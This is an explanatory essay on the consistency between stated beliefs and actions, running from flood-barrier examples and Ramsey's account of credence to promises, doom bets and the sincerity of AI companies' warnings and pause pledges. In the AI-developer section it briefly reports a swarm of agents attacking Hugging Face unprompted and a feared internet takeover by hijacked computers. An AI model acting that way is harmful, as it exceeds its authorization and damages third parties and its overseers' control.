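# Acting on Stated Beliefs: Consistency, Honesty and Trust in People and AI Systems

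## What does it mean to act on a stated belief?

A stated belief is what someone says they take to be true, with or without a number attached. People state beliefs about the weather, their health, the economy and their own plans, and their later actions may or may not fit what they said. Philosophers treat that fit as a question about rationality and honesty. Economists and psychologists measure it in experiments and surveys, and AI researchers have begun to study whether language models act on the beliefs they state.

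A householder who lives beside a river tells a neighbour there is a 30% chance that her ground floor will flood in the coming winter. A barrier for her doors costs 1,000 and would prevent damage of 10,000. She can afford it but doesn't buy it. Perhaps she did not mean what she said, or she meant it and failed to act on it. Or perhaps she has good insurance, and there may be no real mismatch between her belief and her actions. An observer would need to know more about her to tell.

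### Statement, belief and action

A person's words, beliefs and actions can each fit or fail to fit the others. She is sincere when what she says fits what she believes at the time. She acts on her belief when what she does fits what she believes. She shows stated-belief consistency when what she does fits what she says, given her aims and options.

A person can act on her belief without being sincere or matching her conduct to her words. Suppose the householder privately puts the risk at 2% but says 30% because she wants the council to pay for a levee. If she doesn't buy the barrier, she is acting on her belief, but she is insincere and her conduct does not fit her words. Now suppose she buys the barrier to keep up appearances with the council. Anyone who compares her words with her conduct will find them consistent, even though she is still misleading everybody.

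An action can fit both a person's statement and her belief even when the two differ. If she believes 60%, says 30% and buys the barrier, the purchase is consistent with both numbers, though she has stated only half the probability she believes. She can only buy or not buy, while her confidence can take any value from 0 to 100%, so the same purchase fits many levels of confidence.

### Credence and the decision threshold

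A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1. The standard rule for acting on credences is to choose the option with the highest expected value. An option's expected value is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by one's credence in that outcome.

Let p be the householder's credence in a flood, and assume that the barrier always works and that only money matters to her. If she buys nothing, her expected loss is 10,000 × p. If she buys the barrier, she loses 1,000 for certain, so buying is better when p is above 10%. This is the decision threshold, the credence above which an action has the higher expected value. At 30%, her expected loss without the barrier is 3,000, so buying is better, as it would also be at 12% or 90%. In general, the threshold is the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents. If the barrier cost 4,000,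 the threshold would be 40%, and a person who said 30% and bought nothing would be acting consistently with what she said.

Many other choices are between acting on a claim and doing nothing, where acting helps if the claim is true and hurts if it is false. Let p be the probability the person gives the claim, 1 the gain from being right, L the loss from being wrong, and 0 the value of doing nothing. Acting has an expected value of p − (1 − p)L, which is positive when p is greater than L/(1 + L). If the loss equals the gain, the person should act above 50%. If the loss is ten times the gain, the threshold rises to 10/11, or about 91%. Someone who says she is 85% sure of an answer but declines to give it may therefore be consistent, if the loss from an error would be that large.

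Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge philosopher and mathematician, explained credence in terms of action, whereas the rule derives action from credence. In his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*, he proposed that the degree of a belief is roughly "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". He did not think it could be the strength of a feeling, because people feel almost nothing about the things they take most for granted. In his example, a traveller at a crossroads thinks he knows the right road but is not certain, and he sees someone across the fields whom he could ask. The surer he is, the shorter the detour he will make to check.

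The longest detour the traveller would make to ask for directions can be used to calculate p, his credence that he is on the right road. Let r be the value of taking the right road, w the value of setting off on the wrong one, and c the trouble of going to ask. Asking is worth r − c, and pressing on is worth pr + (1 − p)w. The two are equal at the longest detour he would accept, so p = 1 − c/(r − w). If the wrong road would take him an hour longer and he would walk up to fifteen minutes to ask, his credence is 75%. This is his revealed belief, meaning the belief that would best explain his choices, given assumptions about his aims and options.

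On a strict reading of Ramsey's proposal, a credence is just a readiness to act. If no price would ever move the householder to protect herself, then she does not have a credence of 30%, whatever she says. Oddly, this means she has misreported her belief rather than failed to act on it. Ramsey himself left room for a softer reading. He thought the underlying psychology, on which people do what they think most likely to get them what they want, was a useful approximation that could not cover all the facts. A readiness to act also consists in what someone would do across many situations, so the fact that she hasn't bought one barrier is weak evidence about it.

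### Outright belief

Most people say "it will flood" rather than giving a percentage. It is less obvious what actions would fit an outright belief like this than a stated probability.

Ross and Schroeder (2011) illustrate the difficulty with two cases in *Belief, Credence, and Pragmatic Encroachment*. In both, Hannah puts three sandwiches in a refrigerator and tells Sarah that the peanut butter one is on the left, the tuna in the middle and the almond butter on the right. In the first, a friend with no allergies asks for almond butter, and Sarah points to the right and says that this is the almond butter sandwich. In the second, the guest is her nephew, for whom peanut butter would be fatal. Sarah can recognise the tuna by sight but cannot tell the other two apart, so she gives him the tuna, although he would slightly prefer almond butter. Her evidence is the same in both cases, but in the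 second L is enormous, so the threshold rises towards 100%.

Philosophers disagree about whether Sarah still believes, in the nephew's case, that the almond butter is on the right. On one family of views, to believe something is to have a credence in it high enough to make it rational to act as if it were true in the circumstances. On these views, Sarah has stopped believing it because her credence is no longer high enough, even though she has learned nothing new about the sandwiches. Ross and Schroeder reject this and hold that outright belief involves a default disposition to treat a proposition as true in one's reasoning, which high stakes can override. On their account, Sarah can keep her belief and still serve the tuna.

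Their argument starts from the limits of human calculation. In their example, Renzo must return a DVD on time or pay a $5 fine. One train costs $2 but has an even chance of not stopping where he needs it to, and the other costs $3 and will certainly stop. The expected costs are $4.50 and $3, so he takes the more expensive train. He has ignored the chance, say one in ten thousand, that the scanner will reject his ticket and make him buy another. Including it would change the expected costs to $4.5002 and $3.0003, which is twice the work for the same answer. People can't calculate every small risk like this, so they have to treat some uncertain things as settled. A disposition to do so automatically is useful as long as it can switch off when there is danger.

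The two kinds of belief also differ in what makes them wrong. If the winter stays dry, someone who said "it will flood" was wrong, but someone who said "30%" was not, because she took no stand on whether the flood would come. Ross and Schroeder, who credit the point to Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath, use it against any view that reduces outright belief to a high credence.

Their account seems more useful here because it fits how people hold one another to their words. A man who says the ice on the pond will bear his weight, then sends the children round by the path, has not contradicted himself. A stated credence gives a sharper test than a plain assertion because, once we know what is at stake, we can tell whether a figure such as 30% meets the threshold for acting.

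### The form of the norm

Stating a credence above the decision threshold for an action does not mean that a person ought to take the action. Suppose the householder misread the flood map and all the evidence puts the risk at 1%. A norm that required her to act on her stated credence would have her spend 1,000 because of her own mistake. *The Normativity of Rationality*, a survey of the philosophical debate, gives a starker example, in which someone intends to get a job and believes that the only way to get it is to assassinate his main rival. It does not follow from this intention and belief that he ought to intend the killing, since a vicious plan cannot justify itself.

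The usual solution is to apply the "ought" to the whole conditional, which philosophers call giving it wide scope. *A Problem for the Unity of Normativity* credits this approach to work by the philosopher John Broome in 1999. "If you want to poison your aunt, you ought to use cyanide" implies that anyone who has this wish is obliged to use cyanide. "You ought, if you want to poison your aunt, to use cyanide" does not imply this, because a person can satisfy it by giving up the wish.

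In its wide-scope form, stated-belief consistency requires that, if a speaker stands by a stated credence, she takes an action when that credence is above the decision threshold for it, given her aims and options, and refrains when it is below. The householder can therefore comply either by buying the barrier or by withdrawing her stated credence of 30%. The norm forbids only standing by that credence without buying the barrier, and doesn't determine which of the two she should change.

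The phrase "stands by" matters because a person can change her mind between stating a belief and acting on it. Broome (2007), in *Is rationality normative?*, states a related requirement exactly: if a person believes that she ought to do something, and believes that she will do it if and only if she intends to, then she intends to do it. This requirement concerns states of mind she has at the same moment, but a statement and an action can be months apart. If the householder said 30% in September, and better forecasts in November lowered her estimate to 3%, she breaks no norm of consistency by keeping her money, although her neighbour may still be relying on the old figure.

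The two ways to satisfy the wide-scope norm, acting on the belief and dropping it, do not seem equally good. Niko Kolodny and Mark Schroeder raise this objection to wide-scope requirements in general. Someone who believes he ought to act but does not intend to can become consistent by dropping the belief, but this hardly seems rational. Likewise, the householder could revise the stated risk to 5% merely because barriers are expensive. Defenders of the wide-scope view answer that other principles explain why this is wrong. Critics reply that those principles will either bring back the original problem or make the wide-scope norm unnecessary.

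The defenders have an easier case when it comes to stated beliefs. A credence ought to follow the evidence whether or not anyone is about to act on it, and a speaker ought to say what she believes. Those norms already rule out settling on 5% because it is convenient. The consistency norm still adds something, since a person can have a well-founded credence, report it accurately and still not buy the barrier. It is harder to say whether she has any reason to avoid this combination of belief and inaction as such, and Broome says he is agnostic about the parallel question for rationality as a whole.

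*The Normativity of Rationality* also reports a different objection, from Kieran Setiya. In his example, a smoker intends to smoke, believes that he must buy cigarettes to do so, and cannot get rid of either attitude. He can be coherent only by intending to buy cigarettes, so it seems that he ought to intend to buy them after all. The objection has less force against a norm about statements, because people can nearly always take back a number they have stated, even though they may be unable to get rid of a craving.

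### Reports, intentions and promises

The householder reported a belief. If she had instead said "I'm going to buy a barrier", or promised the neighbour whose cellar adjoins hers that she would buy one, buying nothing would have been a different sort of failure.

Searle, in *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, explains part of the difference between asserting and promising with an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he takes. At the door the two lists are identical. But if the detective wrote "bacon" when the man took pork chops, he can correct the mistake by changing his list. If the shopper took pork chops when his list said bacon, changing the list would not correct his mistake. Searle calls this a difference in direction of fit. Assertions are supposed to match the world, while promises are supposed to get the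 world to match them. An assertion also expresses a belief, and a promise an intention, even when the speaker is insincere and lacks the belief or intention expressed.

This is why someone who has reported a credence of 30% can honestly revise her statement, which is like an entry on the detective's list.

Statements about one's own future conduct are harder to classify, because the speaker can help make them true. In *Prediction and Decision*, Hieronymi (2026) discusses Professor Procrastinate, a standard example in this literature. He has strong reason to write a review but predicts that he won't, because he is a procrastinator. If he then doesn't write it, his conduct matches his words completely, but few people would praise him for being consistent.

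Owens (2006), in *A simple theory of promising*, compares what a speaker owes when he predicts that he will do something with what he owes when he announces a decision to do it. On Friday, the organiser of a coach party to Saturday's anti-war demonstration wants to know whether to keep the speaker a seat. The speaker might only predict that he will come, since he wants to read Saturday's newspapers before deciding. He must then not mislead the organiser, must have reasonable grounds for the prediction, and must give warning if it is likely to fail. But if the newspapers convince him that the war is justified, he has no duty to march. If he has already decided to go and merely announces the decision, his duties are much the same. He must be honest about his intention and about how likely he is to carry it out, and he must give warning if he changes his mind.

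Someone who promises to come takes on a duty to turn up. Warning people in time that he won't be there does not release him from it, and neither does having meant the promise when he made it. An insincere promise is also binding, because the deceiver misleads people by taking on an obligation he doesn't plan to meet.

Owens has a good counterexample to the idea that a promise binds more tightly because it gives the hearer more certainty. You will enjoy a party only if a certain acquaintance stays away, and he assures you that he will, because his doctor says the side effects of a vaccine will keep him in bed for 48 hours. This gives you more certainty than most people's intentions would. Yet if the doctor turns out to be wrong, the acquaintance is free to go to the party, though perhaps he should warn you. He would not be free to go if he had promised to stay away. Conversely, a speaker can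 say that he has decided to join a march, that the organiser would be sensible to count on him, and that he is not promising. Saying that he is not promising removes the duty to march but leaves the organiser with the same information.

On Owens's view, the hearer of a promise gains authority over whether the speaker keeps it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), a promissory obligation is voluntary, and the promisor owes it only to the promisee, who can cancel it. Roth (2016), in *Intention, Expectation, and Promissory Obligation*, points out that an eavesdropper may be just as confident as the promisee that the promisor will keep the promise, but cannot release him from it. Roth argues that a promise normally does not bind until the promisee accepts it, while Seana Shiffrin thinks it is enough that the promisee does not reject it.

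So the householder who said 30% and bought nothing has not broken a promise to her neighbour. She can make her words and conduct consistent again without anyone's permission, either by buying the barrier or by lowering her estimate if the evidence supports it. If she had promised him that she would buy the barrier, she would still have to buy it after a better forecast, unless he released her from the promise.

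## How can one tell whether an action contradicts a stated belief?

Suppose a householder says there is a 30% chance of a flood but doesn't buy a flood barrier that costs 1,000. Before her neighbour can accuse her of contradicting herself, he needs to know how likely she would have to think a flood was before she bought the barrier. He can't infer this from her choice, which depends on both how likely she thinks a flood is and how much she expects it to cost her. She might have made the same choice because she thought a flood had only a 5% chance of costing her 10,000, an expected loss of 500. She might also have believed the 30% figure but expected her insurer to pay for all but 2,000 of the damage, which would make her expected loss 600.

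### What a choice leaves open

The 10% threshold was calculated as if every unit of money mattered equally to her. Most people are more risk-averse, because losing their last thousand would hurt them more than losing their first. Suppose she has savings of 20,000, and that losing half her savings would be equally bad for her however much she had. She should then buy the barrier if her credence in a flood is above about 7%. If she has only 12,000, the threshold is about 5%, because a flood would leave her with very little. But if she has 600, she can't buy the barrier at all, and an observer who didn't know her bank balance might wrongly conclude that she doesn't believe a flood is coming.

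The threshold also depends on how much difference the barrier would make. If the water comes up through the floor in three floods out of four, the barrier prevents only a quarter of the expected damage, and the threshold rises from 10% to 40%. Someone who thinks a flood is 30% likely then has good reason not to buy the barrier. If the water always comes up through the floor, she shouldn't buy it even when she is certain of a flood.

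Her neighbour could learn more by comparing several choices. Suppose a burst pipe would do as much damage as a flood, and they both know that the pipe has an 8% chance of bursting. If she would pay up to 800 for cover against the burst pipe and also up to 800 for a flood barrier that always works, she must think a flood is about 8% likely too, however much she minds a ruined floor or dislikes risk. Observers seldom get such a clear comparison, so they usually have to guess at a person's aims and options before they can infer anything about that person's beliefs.

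### Bets as a measure of belief

A bet puts a known sum of money at stake. Someone who stakes *a* to win *b* expects to gain on average if she thinks her chance of winning is above *a*/(*a* + *b*). Staking 10,000 to win 40,000 if economic growth speeds up is therefore a good bet only for someone who thinks this is more than 20% likely. Anyone who claims to be 50% sure but turns the bet down would need to explain why.

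A bet that seems to contradict a stated belief may have another explanation. Ramsey thought that betting was a sound but inexact way to measure belief. Extra money matters less to people who already have a lot, some people enjoy or dislike betting for its own sake, and the offer of a bet can change a person's opinion. A bet can also offset other losses. Suppose a householder says there is a 30% chance that her street will flood, but stakes 100 to win 200 if it does. An observer would infer a credence above 33%. She may still believe 30%, because she would need the money more after a flood, so the bet is partly insurance. Some economists argue that people ought to bet on what they claim, but even a person who accepts this may be unable to show her exact credence by betting.

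### A bet on the end of the world

An ordinary bet is no use to someone who predicts the end of the world, because if she is right, she can't collect her winnings. Someone who doubts her prediction can instead pay her first. She spends the money while she can and repays a larger sum if the world survives.

Bryan Caplan, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, made such a bet in January 2017. Under the terms Caplan (2017) published, he paid Yudkowsky $100 at once, and Yudkowsky owes him $200, adjusted for inflation, unless "nonaligned AI" ends the world before 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if there are still biological humans on the surface of the Earth, or if somebody who controls an AI system uses it to end the world on purpose.

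Let p be the pessimist's credence that the world will end before she has to repay the bet. She receives 100 now and repays 200 in thirteen years if the world survives, so her expected repayment is (1 − p) × 200. Ignoring interest, she comes out ahead if p is above 50%. But she can earn interest on the 100 in the meantime. At 4% a year after inflation, it grows to about 167, so the bet is worth taking if (1 − p) × 200 is less than 167, or p is above about 17%. At 5.5%, it grows to about 200 and the threshold falls to about zero. Caplan said that in his mind he was mainly betting that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%.

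Even the figure of 17% is too strong, because it depends on the 167 being safe whatever happens, and savings are worth nothing after the end of the world. A pessimist with 100 in the bank can spend it today and be 167 poorer in 2030 if the world survives, while the bet gives her the same 100 to spend but leaves her 200 poorer. Spending her savings or borrowing at 4% is therefore a better way to act on her belief than taking the bet, whether she puts the chance of doom at 1% or 99%. If she cared only about money, she would refuse the bet at any credence, so her refusal would not show that she expects the world to survive.

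Caplan's side of the bet is no more informative. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, he loses it with or without the bet if the world ends, and he does better with the bet if it doesn't. Apart from the risk that Yudkowsky fails to pay, he should accept however likely he thinks the end of the world is. Scott Sumner, another economist, made much the same point in a comment below Caplan's post. He asked how the deal differed from any other loan, and whether the end of the world would also cancel his mortgage. His best answer was that two well-known people were putting their predictions on record.

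Yudkowsky's own explanation of the bet had little to do with odds. He commented that he had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, while Caplan had won all of his, so he asked Caplan to bet that the world would survive, jokingly hoping to exploit Caplan's luck. He stressed that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance" on his part, so its terms were not a reliable guide to his credence. He added, however, that people might draw conclusions from the fact that survival until 2030 was the most he felt he could ask for.

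Caplan reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that one more person has since accepted the same terms, taking $250 and agreeing to repay $500 in 2030. This loan is more expensive because it runs for fewer years, so it is somewhat better evidence that the borrower means what he says, but it doesn't show how high his credence is. An even shorter wait gives stronger evidence. Economists have offered a similar choice to people who expected an apocalypse on a particular date, which was so close that interest hardly mattered. People who disagree about AI can also bet on something that would come before a catastrophe, such as a jump in economic growth, so that the bet is settled while both sides can still spend the money.

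### What interest rates imply about expectations

Long-term interest rates should partly reflect what people expect of the future, because lending is partly a bet that the lender will be alive to be repaid and will value the money. *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, a 2024 working paper by Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish, applies this idea to AI that would either raise economic growth enormously or kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now, and so do people who expect to be dead. Both groups save less and want to borrow more, which pushes interest rates up. An investor can therefore expect higher rates without knowing whether AI will turn out well or badly.

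A standard approximation for the real interest rate is r = i + x + kg, where i is people's impatience, x is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the expected growth of consumption, and k is how fast extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Suppose that i is 0.5%, k is 1, and people expect 1% growth a year and no extinction. The real rate is then 1.5%. If they expected 10% growth a year, it would rise to 10.5%. If they expected 1% growth but a 5% chance of extinction each year, it would rise to 6.5%.

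*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) applies the argument to artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do the work people do. In May 2023 the US real interest rate was 1.2% over one year and 1.6% over thirty years, which the paper calls "utterly at odds" with such AI arriving within twenty years. The paper treats share prices as a weaker guide, because AI might raise some companies' profits and wipe out other companies.

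The main objection is that prices reflect a belief only if the people who hold it can profit from trading on it. Someone who expects a catastrophe can't collect anything afterwards. She could borrow money and spend it first, but no bank will lend her large sums for thirty years at a government's rate. Defenders of the argument reply that she can bet against long-term bonds now and take her profit before the catastrophe, when other investors come to share her fears. If the thirty-year rate rose from 1.6% to 4.6%, a bond that makes a single payment after thirty years would lose about 58% of its price.

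This is a good reply, but to profit she has to be right about when other investors will change their minds as well as about AI, and she may run out of money first. Low rates are therefore reasonable evidence that investors as a whole, weighted by wealth, did not expect AI to transform the world soon. They are much weaker evidence that those investors were right, and they can't show whether any particular person means what he says about AI.

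### AI developers who warn of catastrophe

The best-known suspicion of this kind concerns the companies that build the most advanced AI systems. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, wrote that AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He also pointed to an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had already warned that AI capable of full self-improvement might raise the risk of humans losing control.

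Anthropic kept building models during this time. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models on 9 November, according to *Same Song, New Ticker* in the independent newsletter Tech Trenches. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* had noted the tension in September, when Anthropic was preparing to sell shares and xAI, whose owner Elon Musk had endorsed the essay, had raised $20 billion.

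Critics draw two conclusions from this. Some say that nobody who really believed in the danger would carry on, so the warnings must be marketing. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* (Alberto) reports this reading of the September essay, along with the opposite complaint that the essay did not go nearly far enough. Others take Amodei at his word and condemn what he does. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) accuses him of recklessness, comparing him to a driver doing 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes to slow down a little when he ought to stop the car.

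### The level of risk and the change in risk

Whether people stop doing something they believe is seriously dangerous depends partly on how much difference stopping would make. The charge of insincerity overlooks this by assuming that the belief alone is enough to make them stop. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says the chance of disaster from AI isn't fixed. He thinks it depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it. He says Anthropic's strategy was to reduce the overall risk below what it would be if the company didn't exist, by developing safety methods and pressing its rivals to match them.

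An executive who sincerely says that the risk of catastrophe is 20% if his company carries on should stop in some cases and continue in others. Let q be the risk if the company stops, L the loss from a catastrophe, and G the value of everything he would give up by stopping, including medical benefits as well as profits. He should stop if (20% − q) × L is greater than G. Suppose G is 1 and L is 1,000. If his company is the only one building AI and stopping would end the danger, q is zero. Stopping would then reduce the expected loss by 200 and give up only 1, so he should stop. If rivals would build much the same systems without him, q might be 19.95%. Stopping would then reduce the expected loss by only 0.5, so he can coherently continue. If his company makes the whole industry safer, q might be 21%, and he should continue even if there is no profit in it.

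This defence is coherent, but it depends on the company's net effect on the risk, which nobody can observe. Suppose the executive thinks that his company adds three percentage points to the risk by speeding up the race and removes four through its research and example, lowering the risk by one point overall. If the benefit is really only two points, he is raising the risk by one point. A person whose career and fortune depend on the company has strong reasons to prefer the higher estimate of the benefit. Amodei says that being ahead helps Anthropic raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field.

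Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into a race towards superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, as well as a race to be safe. He thinks the safety race will still end with badly inadequate standards, in which case it would not justify the race towards superintelligence. His disagreement with Amodei is largely about Anthropic's effect on the danger. Amodei could believe everything he says about the danger and still be wrong, or be fooling himself, about his own company's effect on it.

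The defence that one company can achieve little by stopping alone doesn't apply to a rule that slows every company at once. If such a rule would lower the risk from 20% to 15%, it would be worth 50 on the same scale, far more than the gain of 1 that a single company might lose. A developer who sincerely offers this defence should want the rule even though it would bind him too. He could object that companies in other countries would go ahead, and Amodei does insist, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* notes, that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States. But a developer who makes this objection should also support an international agreement.

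The same reasoning applies to employees. "Pacing the Frontier" is also the name of an open letter from staff at leading AI companies. Someone who signs such a letter and keeps working for their employer may be consistent, since their resignation would probably change even less than their employer's withdrawal.

### Lobbying and safety spending

A company might keep building AI whether or not it means its warnings, so an observer needs evidence that is more likely in one case than the other. Suppose she starts out 50% confident that the company is sincere. If a sincere company would have a 60% chance of delaying an important training run, and an insincere one a 30% chance, then a delay should raise her confidence to 67%. An essay should move her less, because it takes little effort to write and a company that wanted only publicity would be nearly as likely to publish one.

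Lobbying against any rule that bound all developers would be strong evidence of insincerity. Anthropic's public record on this is fairly good. In his November essay, Amodei calls for a law with mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside each company, limits on the use of AI to improve AI, and powers to slow the most advanced development. He acknowledged in September that people had accused Anthropic of welcoming rules that burden smaller rivals, which a cynic might say established companies often do. But he also says that obeying the law should not protect AI companies from being sued for harm, and that states should be free to go further in most areas. It is harder to see how those positions would help Anthropic's profits. Mowshowitz, who is often critical of the company, strongly agrees with both. Its lobbyists' private requests would be better evidence than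 an essay.

Spending on safety is harder to judge. According to UA.News, Amodei says that dozens of engineers have moved from improving the models' capabilities to working on alignment (making a model's aims match those its developers intend) and security, and that more than 100 others are moving. He also says Anthropic has fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. If these figures are right, the company is committing real resources to this work. But the figures come from the company itself, and security protects its commercial secrets as well as the public. An observer would want to know what share of its staff and computing power goes to safety, and whether that share is growing along with the danger the company describes.

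### The changed pause pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the old policy set out capability levels and the protections each would require, and committed the company to pausing if it could not keep up with those requirements. PC Gamer quotes the original policy as saying that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

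Version 3.0, of 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. Anthropic (2026) said the new version would reinforce what had worked and make its decisions more transparent and accountable. According to Firstpost, the company attributed the change to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, says Anthropic replaced hard commitments with arguments that seem reasonable to itself. He also credits the earlier policy with achievements including stronger safeguards and similar frameworks at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

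Dropping its pledge to pause is weak evidence that Anthropic's leaders don't believe in the danger. A pause by one company may achieve very little if rivals go ahead anyway, and someone who fears AI can see this as easily as someone who doesn't. The change is better evidence of how far to rely on the company's commitments. A pledge is more like a promise than a report, so a company can't honour it just by rewriting it. A pledge to pause would also matter precisely when the company faced competition. Although Anthropic announced the change openly, anybody who had relied on the old pledge learned that it would not hold under those conditions.

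Anthropic has kept a later commitment, at least by its own account. In September Amodei said that the company would give outside evaluators lasting access like that of employees, whether or not others did the same, and in November he reported that it had begun working with them. He made no such commitment on the other two steps of his plan, coordination among companies in democratic countries and coordination between governments, because they depend on other people.

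### Pauses in training

In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) described the leading companies in mid-August as "sort of paused", like racing drivers under a yellow flag, and noted that they had no formal agreement to pause. A company gives up less by waiting when its rivals are waiting too, so a shared pause is weaker evidence of sincerity than a pause one company takes alone.

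In September OpenAI went further and paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for safety and security work, at what it called a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Its agents had already caused trouble by then, so a company worried only about its reputation or lawsuits might also have paused. At the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* gave keeping people in control as a reason both to continue building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI added that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender that control, according to NDTV Profit. Nobody can test this statement until the company faces such a choice.

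No incident forced Anthropic to delay pretraining its next model. Amodei wrote that the company had put off this long first stage, in which a model acquires its basic abilities, "by at least six weeks, from November to January" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He called this a very substantial delay in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic also said it would wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable.

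Tech Trenches raises a serious doubt about how outsiders could know whether Anthropic really delayed its training run, since nobody else saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when its security is good enough to begin. The newsletter still believes the schedule did change, because Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, where a false statement carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the morning the essay made headlines. Some of this probably came from index funds that had to buy the stock that day, as the newsletter says, but investors do not seem to have regarded the delay as expensive. Tech Trenches considers Anthropic's earlier decision to hold back its Mythos model from February to June a better example of restraint, because Amodei says the company probably gave up a significant part of a several-month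 lead by doing so.

The November delay may also have little effect on the danger. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days because Anthropic's other research continues, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. If Anthropic kept to the 14-day rule the whole time AI was taking over AI research, he expects it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and of nearly all office work by about four, but Häggström finds even that hopelessly inadequate.

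In September Amodei had written that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Three days is less than 1% of a year, so if Lifland is right, what Anthropic has done alone is tiny compared with what Amodei says would help. This isn't a contradiction, because he expects most of the time to come from laws and agreements that bind everybody. But such a short delay is weak evidence of his sincerity, and his support for those laws matters more.

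Lifland wants AI companies to stop research and development as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown, and he thinks many years may be necessary. Amodei says that pausing is neither feasible nor desirable, that it is possible to build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". It would be much easier to hold him to this if he said in advance what evidence would change his mind. The evaluators inside Anthropic could then check whether that evidence had appeared, and whether the company had stopped.

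## Why should anyone act on the beliefs they state, and when should they not?

A person whose conduct doesn't fit her words has not necessarily done something wrong. Take the householder who tells her neighbour there is a 30% chance of a flood. Suppose this time that she has no insurance, can easily afford the barrier and hasn't changed her mind, but still buys nothing. Her neighbour might think that she is being foolish, has let him down, will never learn, or lacks the courage to act on what she believes. These complaints rest on different reasons for acting on a stated belief, and none of those reasons applies in every case.

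### Coherence

The householder wants to keep her 10,000, thinks there is a 30% chance of losing it, and won't spend 1,000 to protect it. These attitudes conflict, and the wide-scope norm allows her to resolve the conflict by changing either her estimate or her conduct. Many philosophers think that rationality requires such coherence for its own sake. They have proposed, for example, that nobody should intend to do something while believing that she won't do it.

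Núñez (2019), in *Requirements of intention in light of belief*, argues that rational people break this requirement. A fisherman hears on the radio that a storm is coming and believes that he will survive only if he reaches the shore first. He knows these waters and concludes that he won't make it. But he isn't certain, so he starts the motor and heads for the shore, intending to get there. He intends to do what he believes he won't do, and it would be irrational not to, since he believes that reaching the shore is his only chance of survival.

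A defender of the requirement might say that the fisherman intends only to try. Núñez answers that the fisherman has settled on reaching the shore, guides his actions by that goal and rules out anything that would get in its way, such as stopping to catch more fish. Philosophers of action usually take an intention to consist of these dispositions.

The fisherman's case narrows the argument from coherence without refuting it. Núñez thinks the requirements should apply to what a person takes for granted when she decides what to do, which may differ from what she believes outright. The fisherman believes he won't reach the shore, but he doesn't take it for granted. Núñez finds that one requirement survives his objection, namely that a person who believes she ought to do something should intend to do it. The philosopher Ralph Wedgwood had offered a counterexample in which someone is fairly sure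 she ought to choose option A, but A will destroy the world if she is wrong, so she chooses B, which is at worst slightly inferior. Núñez replies that this person doesn't really believe she ought to choose A, in the sense of "ought" that guides action, because the risk of destroying the world is evidence that she ought not to.

The householder can't use the fisherman's excuse, because a credence of 30% already includes her uncertainty. The argument from coherence still applies to her.

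But it doesn't give her neighbour grounds for complaint. She would be just as incoherent if she had only written the figure in a diary nobody else saw. And if she privately believed 2% and lied to him, her attitudes would be coherent. Coherence can explain why she should act on what she believes, but not why it matters that she told her neighbour.

### Reliance

The neighbour might decide whether to buy his own barrier based on what she told him. The philosopher Richard Moran argues that a speaker who tells somebody something assures them that it is true and takes responsibility for it, rather than merely offering her belief as evidence. Karen Jones, whom Plakias quotes in *Publishing, Belief, and Self-Trust*, writes that people who assert something present themselves "as willing to stand by the truth" of it. John Hawthorne and Jason Stanley argue that a person should treat a claim as a reason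 for acting only if she knows it. If the householder tells her neighbour flatly that the river will flood, she is inviting him to treat this as a reason for acting, and he can fairly ask why she isn't acting on it herself.

But speakers and hearers often have different amounts to lose. In another of Núñez's examples, a man believes that his blood type is O-positive because several doctors have told him so. If a student asks for his blood type for a survey, he should just answer. If a paramedic asks because she is about to give him a transfusion, he should pay $10 for a test to make sure. The student has no reason to complain that he stated a belief he wouldn't rely on for a transfusion.

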